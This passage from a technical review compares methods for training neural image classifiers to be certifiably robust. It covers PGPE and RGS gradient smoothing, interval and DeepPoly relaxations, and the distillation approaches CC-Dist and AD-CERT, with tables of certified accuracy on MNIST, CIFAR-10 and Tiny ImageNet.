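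Two methods estimate the gradient of this average, which cannot be computed exactly for a network. PGPE draws random perturbations of the weights in pairs, one the negative of the other, and moves the weights according to which side has the lower loss. It needs no gradient of the relaxation, but its 256 samples covered only a small part of the weight space. Randomised gradient smoothing (RGS) averages ordinary gradients at a few randomly perturbed copies of the weights. It used two samples and ran up to 40 times faster than PGPE.

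RGS doesn't fully smooth away a jump. In the one-neuron example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 turns the jump at w = 0 into a slope of about −3.5, but RGS averages the slopes on either side, 0 and 1, and gets 0.5, which has the wrong sign. So its good results probably don't come from following the loss correctly across jumps.

The next table gives certified accuracy for a small three-layer network. MN-BaB verified the network in every case, so the training relaxation no longer limits the certificate.

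| Dataset and radius | IBP, ordinary gradient | DeepPoly, ordinary gradient | IBP, PGPE | DeepPoly, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23 | 90.04 | 87.02 | 91.53 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23 | 66.69 | 74.00 | 74.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69 | 36.72 | 34.09 | 38.95 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72 | 22.97 | 21.75 | 22.19 |

Even under this stronger verifier, IBP does best in every row when training uses ordinary gradients, while DeepPoly, which gives the same bounds as CROWN, does best in every row when training uses PGPE. But DeepPoly with PGPE beats IBP with ordinary gradients only at the two smaller radii. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it also raised standard accuracy from 48.05% to 54.17%.

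RGS made it possible to train a five-layer network. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, IBP certified 45.36%, DeepPoly with ordinary gradients 53.16%, and DeepPoly with RGS 54.91%. Most of the improvement over IBP came from the tighter relaxation, and smoothing added less than two points. On a wider version of the network, DeepPoly with RGS certified 59.34%, three points more than the best competing method tested on it.

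Relaxations tighter than DeepPoly have rarely been tried in training. PGPE can use any bound, including one from α-CROWN or multi-neuron constraints. On a very small MNIST network, training using α-CROWN with one step of slope optimisation gave 85.15% certified accuracy, compared with 85.00% for DeepPoly. Balauca and colleagues did not train with multi-neuron constraints, and DeepPoly already required too much computation for the seven-layer networks that achieve the best results.

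### Current certified accuracies

Most leading methods still use intervals in training but reduce their weight. MTL-IBP, for example, minimises

(1 − α)·(loss at an attacked input) + α·(interval loss).

This sum can be lower than the true worst-case loss, so it is not a sound bound. The certificates are still sound, because a separate verifier proves robustness after training.

Two methods from 2026 add a teacher, a network of the same architecture trained only against attacks. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) describes CC-Dist, in which the new network learns to match the teacher's last hidden layer. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes AD-CERT, in which the new network learns to match the teacher's class probabilities when under attack. Both methods combine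 this with interval bounds.

The table gives standard accuracy followed by certified accuracy for seven-layer ReLU networks. AD-CERT used α,β-CROWN as its verifier. CC-Dist used OVAL, a branch-and-bound tool with similar bounds and a limit of 600 seconds per image.

| Dataset and radius | IBP alone | CC-Dist | AD-CERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.87 / 98.26 | – | 99.25 / 98.53 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.54 / 93.80 | – | 98.85 / 93.98 |
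| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 81.55 / 64.60 | 79.21 / 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 55.13 / 35.52 | 53.69 / 35.84 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 26.77 / 19.82 | 43.78 / 27.88 | 40.06 / 28.19 |

Melis and colleagues claim the best certified accuracy for ReLU networks in all five settings. But at 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the standard network from the 2026 verification competition had higher accuracy on both unperturbed images (83.54%) and certified accuracy (66.04%). At 8/255, a different architecture called SortNet reaches 40.39% certified accuracy. Its output cannot change more than its input, so it needs no relaxation of ReLUs.

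The differences between CC-Dist and AD-CERT are too small to show which is better. Over six runs on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CC-Dist's certified accuracy averaged 64.43%, with a confidence interval of ±0.24. When Melis and colleagues retrained CC-Dist with their own teacher and settings, its certified accuracy was only 59.80%.

Mixing in attacks has a much clearer advantage. Compared with IBP alone, it adds about nine points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and eight on Tiny ImageNet, but less than one point on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and on MNIST. Baader and colleagues showed that tighter relaxations can in principle represent more functions exactly, but no method in this table uses one in its training loss.

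### Two kinds of trade-off

For a fixed network, a verifier can use more computing time to certify more images. This doesn't change the network's predictions, so standard accuracy stays the same.

Training a network to be certifiable trades standard accuracy for certified accuracy. De Palma compared CC-Dist networks with their teachers, certifying the first 500 test images of each dataset. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the teacher had 88.23% standard accuracy but only 1.2% certified accuracy, while the CC-Dist network had 81.55% standard and 64.4% certified accuracy. At 8/255, standard accuracy fell much further, from 78.16% to 55.13%, while certified accuracy rose from 0% to 35.8%.

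The weight on the interval loss controls this second trade-off. When Melis and colleagues lowered the weight on Tiny ImageNet, standard accuracy rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then fell sharply once the network became too hard to verify.

The two trade-offs are connected because the best network to train depends on the verifier. In CC-Dist, giving the teacher more influence raises standard accuracy but eventually makes the network harder to certify. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, De Palma found that certified accuracy peaked at a lower level of teacher influence with fast incomplete verifiers than with branch and bound. A stronger verifier can therefore justify training a more accurate network that a weaker verifier could not certify.

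### How much extra constraints can add after training

None of these studies ran the same verifier with and without extra constraints on its trained networks. But extra constraints can't raise certified accuracy above accuracy under attack. Melis and colleagues measured accuracy under attack for the AD-CERT networks with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks.

| Dataset and radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Most that any verifier could add |
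|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.53 | 98.55 | 0.02 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.98 | 94.64 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 65.08 | 68.39 | 3.31 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.84 | 36.69 | 0.85 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 28.19 | 31.14 | 2.95 |

Extra constraints, faster bounds and longer searches could each provide part of this possible improvement. The possible improvement is larger for CC-Dist, at 6.2 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 4.7 on Tiny ImageNet. It is only 0.1 points for a network trained with IBP alone on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

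The gain was 2.8 percentage points from OptC2V on the MNIST network trained with relaxed bounds, and 0.6 percentage points from PRIMA on the CIFAR-10 ResNet.

Tighter relaxations have far more room to raise certified accuracy on networks trained only against attacks than on networks trained to be certifiable. De Palma's CIFAR-10 teacher network for perturbations of radius 2/255 withstood AutoAttack on 73.26% of images, but branch and bound certified almost none of them with ten minutes per image.
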